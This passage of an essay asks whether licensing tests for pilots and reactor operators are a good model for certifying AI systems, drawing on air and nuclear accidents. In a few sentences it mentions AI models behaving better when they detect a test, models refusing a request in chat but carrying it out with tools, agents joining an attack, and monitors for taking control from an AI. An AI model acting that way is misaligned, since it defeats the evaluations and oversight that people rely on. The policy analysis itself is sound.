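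This background knowledge covers much of what the test leaves out, which helps to explain why most crews who lost their speed readings in cruise survived. The argument is therefore stronger for AI systems than for people, because examiners can't assume that an AI system has the same knowledge. Missy Cummings, a former Navy pilot who studies automation, said in Duke Today (2018) that a few stickers on a stop sign could make an automated car read it as a speed limit sign. Cummings has also argued that driverless cars should have to pass a vision test, according to the blog post *What a Navy Pilot Says About Driverless Cars* (2018). The sticker example suggests that the human version of the test would not be enough, because it doesn't check for this kind of error.

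Existing approvals of machines also depend on people. *Assured Autonomy* (2020) says that certification works for airliners and nuclear plants partly because people handle the exceptional situations. *Certifying an Autonomous System to Complete Tasks Currently Reserved for Qualified Pilots* explains that the US Navy clears an aircraft on the assumption that a qualified pilot will fly it. The pilot's own qualification depends largely on a commander's trust in the pilot's decisions when something goes wrong. If software replaces the pilot, the aircraft's clearance rests on an assumption that no longer holds.

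### How much follows from the failures?

Licensed crews have failed in situations their tests didn't cover, although few of the accidents are clear examples of this, and the Colgan captain failed in a situation that the tests did cover. The weakest step in the argument is the one from these failures to a general doubt about licences, because a test can be informative even if some of the people who pass it fail later.

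Suppose that 60 per cent of candidates would cope with a particular unfamiliar emergency. Let *a* be the share of those candidates who pass the licensing test, and *b* the share of the others who pass. Then, among the people who hold a licence:

share who would cope = 0.6a ÷ (0.6a + 0.4b)

When *a* is 0.9, the share stays at 60 per cent if *b* is also 0.9, so the licence adds no information. The share rises to 69 per cent if *b* is 0.6, and to 93 per cent if *b* is 0.1. The accidents show only that *b* is above zero. Its value is unknown because nobody has put people who failed the test through the same emergencies.

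So the accidents show that a pilot's licence does not guarantee that a crew will cope with anything reasonably close to what it has practised, though the safety assumptions behind flight 447 came close to including such a guarantee. The accidents do not show that a licence is weak evidence.

The claim that AI systems will meet untested situations is much easier to defend. London and Danks note that autonomous systems are, almost by definition, meant for conditions that nobody can specify in advance. Heavy use makes meeting them routine. A system that handles ten million requests a day will meet a one-in-a-million situation about ten times a day, whereas most airline pilots retire without meeting a serious emergency. A developer can reduce the number by restricting what the system does, but even the van with fixed routes will eventually come to a closed road.

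We can't infer from the crews' confusion that a neural network will also fail to recognise an emergency. The crews failed mainly because they didn't recognise the emergency, and surprise and lack of practice made that harder. Software doesn't get startled, and a model with fixed parameters doesn't lose its skill through disuse.

The gap in the crews' tests is more relevant to AI systems than the crews' psychology. If an exercise leaves out the alarms that accompany a real fault, passing it is doubtful evidence that any candidate, human or not, can handle the real fault. But this is a point of logic that would hold even if the accidents had not happened. Experiments on AI systems, such as those in which models refused a request in conversation and then carried it out with tools, are much more direct evidence for the conclusion than any air accident.

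The accidents also show that examiners can leave out the hard part of an emergency. Air France and Airbus had decades of experience but chose an exercise that omitted it, and the NRC licensed operators whose simulator could not reproduce a misleading water level. The people who choose tests for AI systems work with a much younger technology and a shorter record of failures, so there is little reason to expect them to choose better.

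### Many more tests, and many identical copies

Defenders of behavioural certification can reply that examiners can test an AI system far more thoroughly than a person. A reactor operator's simulator examination lasts at most about four and a half hours, whereas examiners can run an AI system through a million simulated emergencies overnight without it tiring. If its developers reset it each time, the system also retains no memory of the previous emergency.

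The reply is good where examiners know what to vary. Virginia Tech researchers chose a small set of driving situations that represent both ordinary traffic and the rare seconds before a crash, then compared automated systems with human averages on them. One of the researchers says in Virginia Tech's *Researchers work to create the ultimate driver's test for automated vehicles* (2026) that "most driving is boring," so the choice of situations matters more than the number of miles driven.

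Test driving alone is a slow way to show that automated cars are safe. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute, calculated that the cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that they kill no more people per mile than human drivers do. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about twelve and a half years. In *AI vs. Human Drivers*, Schneier quotes a passage saying that developers "cannot simply drive their way to safety". Simulation has a different weakness, because a million simulated emergencies can all leave out the same thing. In 2016 IDA's *A Framework for Evidence-Based Licensure of Adaptive Autonomous Systems*, a study for the US Department of Defense, concluded that comprehensive testing of systems that go on learning was impractical or impossible,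 and looked instead at licences based on accumulated evidence.

Developers can also correct every copy of a system at once, with a software update that reaches a whole fleet within days. Each new pilot has to be taught separately, which is partly why false speed readings were still leading crews into stalls 35 years after the 1974 crash. But an update also changes the system that the examiners tested, and fixing one fault may cause another. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) therefore proposes that certificates limiting how independently an agent may act be renewed by the developer whenever the agent or its surroundings change. With frequent updates, that could mean almost continuous examination.

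Identical copies of a program can also fail together. Suppose each crew in the 32 losses of speed readings on Airbus's list had an independent 3 per cent chance of crashing. The chance that all 32 would survive is then 0.97³², or about 38 per cent, and losing more than a handful of aircraft would be extremely unlikely. If copies of one program had flown all 32 flights instead, with a 3 per cent chance that the program mishandles this fault every time, the expected number of crashes would be the same, about one. But there would be a 97 per cent chance of no crashes and a 3 per cent chance of 32.

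Real systems fall between these extremes, because circumstances differ and many models choose their words partly at random. In the Hugging Face attack, some of OpenAI's agents refused to join. An operator would also ground the fleet long before the 32nd crash. But regulators grounded the 737 MAX, which had the same MCAS software on every aircraft, only after the second. A licensing board for AI would have to consider how many copies will run at once, which pilot examiners don't need to do.

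### Skill with the wrong aim

The crews of flight 447 and Three Mile Island wanted the right outcome but misunderstood the situation. An AI system could instead pursue the wrong goal competently, like the CoinRun agent that ran skilfully past the coin. The nearest human parallel is a pilot who flies well but intends harm.

On 24 March 2015 the copilot of Germanwings flight 9525 locked the captain out of the cockpit of an Airbus A320 and flew it into a mountainside in the French Alps, killing all 150 people aboard. His instructors and examiners had rated his flying above standard, according to the BEA's 2016 report. The doctors who renewed his medical certificate knew that he had suffered from depression in 2008 and 2009. Another doctor recommended psychiatric hospital treatment two weeks before the crash, but the certifying doctors did not know this because neither the copilot nor that doctor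 told the authorities.

No test of flying skill could have revealed his intention. The medical examination was the only part of his certification that might have, and it relied heavily on what he chose to disclose. A door reinforced to protect pilots from hijackers then kept the captain out, because its designers had assumed the danger would come from the cabin.

Regulators can leave pilots' aims mostly unexamined because deliberate crashes are very rare and pilots want to get home without being trained to. Nothing guarantees that an AI system will have similarly safe aims, and a model that detects a test may behave better during it, much as the copilot hid his condition from his examiners.

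Examiners of AI have some advantages that the copilot's examiners lacked. They can put the same model through a tempting situation thousands of times, vary whether it seems real, and look for patterns of internal activity that accompany refusal or deceit. These methods are still unreliable, and some are not purely behavioural, which suggests that evidence about a system's aims may have to come partly from inside it.

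### What surrounds a licence

Regulators meant a pilot's licence to work alongside other safeguards. A second pilot can take over, limits on weather and working hours keep crews out of some dangerous situations, airlines learn about hazards from each other's incident reports, and courts can punish a company that neglects its training. On this view, critics of behavioural certification treat the licence as if it were the only safeguard, and an AI licence would be acceptable if it came with similar safeguards.

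| Support | Airline pilots | AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| A second decision-maker | Two pilots on every airline flight | Human review in some uses, often of a sample |
| Operating limits | Aircraft type, weather, working hours | Strict in some medical trials, loose for general-purpose models |
| Incident reporting | Compulsory reports plus confidential schemes | A few legal duties, otherwise up to the developer |
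| Independent investigation | Permanent bodies with legal powers | Outside reviewers, usually by invitation |
| Liability | Established, but slow | Largely unsettled |

Utah is testing several of these supports. In October 2026 it let the company Nolla Health use AI to prescribe acne treatments without a doctor writing the prescription. The system may choose only from eight creams and gels. According to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026), a physician checks the prescriptions of the first 100 patients in advance and those of the next 400 afterwards. Later reviews cover at least 10 per cent each month. According to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026), a second company's system may renew existing prescriptions for stable adults but may not start a medicine or change a dose.

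Five hundred prescriptions without a serious error would suggest an error rate below about 0.6 per cent for similar patients, which seems reasonable for acne cream, but they would show less about unusual patients. If one patient in 1,000 has a more dangerous condition that looks like acne, there is a 61 per cent chance that none of the first 500 has it, and after those 500, physicians check only a sample. Utah does not treat the arrangement as a licence. Its AI office states that participation doesn't mean the state has "approved, endorsed, certified, or vouched for the product", according to The Western Journal's *AI Is Replacing Doctors Already*.

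Bergman's plan also relies on the system handing a case to a person when it falls outside the licensed scope. This works only if the system detects that the case is outside its scope, and a failure to detect this was what went wrong on flight 447. A licensing examination would therefore need to include cases that only look routine, and give marks for handing them over. Bergman also wants each hospital to test a system on its own patients. He cites a widely used program for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. When researchers at the University of Michigan tested it independently in 2021, it missed two-thirds of the patients who developed the condition.

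Reporting and liability are less developed. California has required the largest AI developers to report critical safety incidents to the state since January 2026, but most of what the public knows about that year's incidents comes from the companies or from investigators they gave access to. The European Union's register of high-risk systems records that a system exists and who provides it. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) points out that the register does not restrict what a system does and probably leaves out most AI agents.

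People also disagree about who should pay for mistakes. Bressman and colleagues would hold the supervising clinician and hospital liable for restricted or high-risk uses, and the developer liable when the system acts more independently. *Unleashing Clinical AI*, a model law from the Cicero Institute, a campaign group, would cap some damages for companies that follow the rules of a state trial. Even the established system is a weak deterrent, since the fines for flight 447 were small and came 17 years after the crash.

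Other safeguards do support licences, but flight 447 had nearly all of them, including a second pilot, incident reports and inspections. Safeguards help most when they fail for different reasons. At Three Mile Island, four operators had the same training and shared the same mistaken belief. Using a second copy of an AI model to check the first might be an even weaker safeguard, since whatever misleads one is likely to mislead the other.

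### Formal guarantees, or only more than tests?

The accidents give little support to critics of testing who want mathematical proof that a system will behave safely. MCAS did what Boeing had designed it to do, and the stall warning on flight 447 stopped because its designers had set it to stop at low measured speeds. A proof that the software matched its specification would have succeeded in both cases, because the mistakes were in the specification. At Three Mile Island the crew lacked a gauge for the water level over the core and an instruction that engineers had already drafted, and providing these didn't require a mathematical proof.

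The accidents showed a need for more than tests of the crew. Someone also had to study how the machine behaved, ask which conditions the exercises left out, and act on reports from other operators. For AI, the equivalents would include inspecting how a system works inside, widening trials in stages, and having investigators who do not need the developer's permission.

Proof may still have a place in certifying AI, because the background knowledge that makes human licences tolerable is missing for AI systems. This reason doesn't depend on the accidents. But the obstacles are large. Engineers normally assure critical software by tracing each requirement through the design to particular lines of code, which they can't do for a network that has learned from data. In *Assuring Safety-Critical Machine Learning Enabled Systems*, a NASA paper, Goodloe outlines a way forward but acknowledges that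 considerable basic research remains.

A more modest approach is to prove that a simple monitor will take control from the AI system when necessary, say if the aircraft slows too much. The monitor can be small enough to verify, and it can work without any explanation of the AI system's actions. Normal law on the A330 protects the aircraft from its pilots in a similar way, but on flight 447 it disengaged when the speed readings failed. Such a monitor also needs an exact limit, which engineers can state for the angle of a wing but nobody has managed to state for good medical advice.
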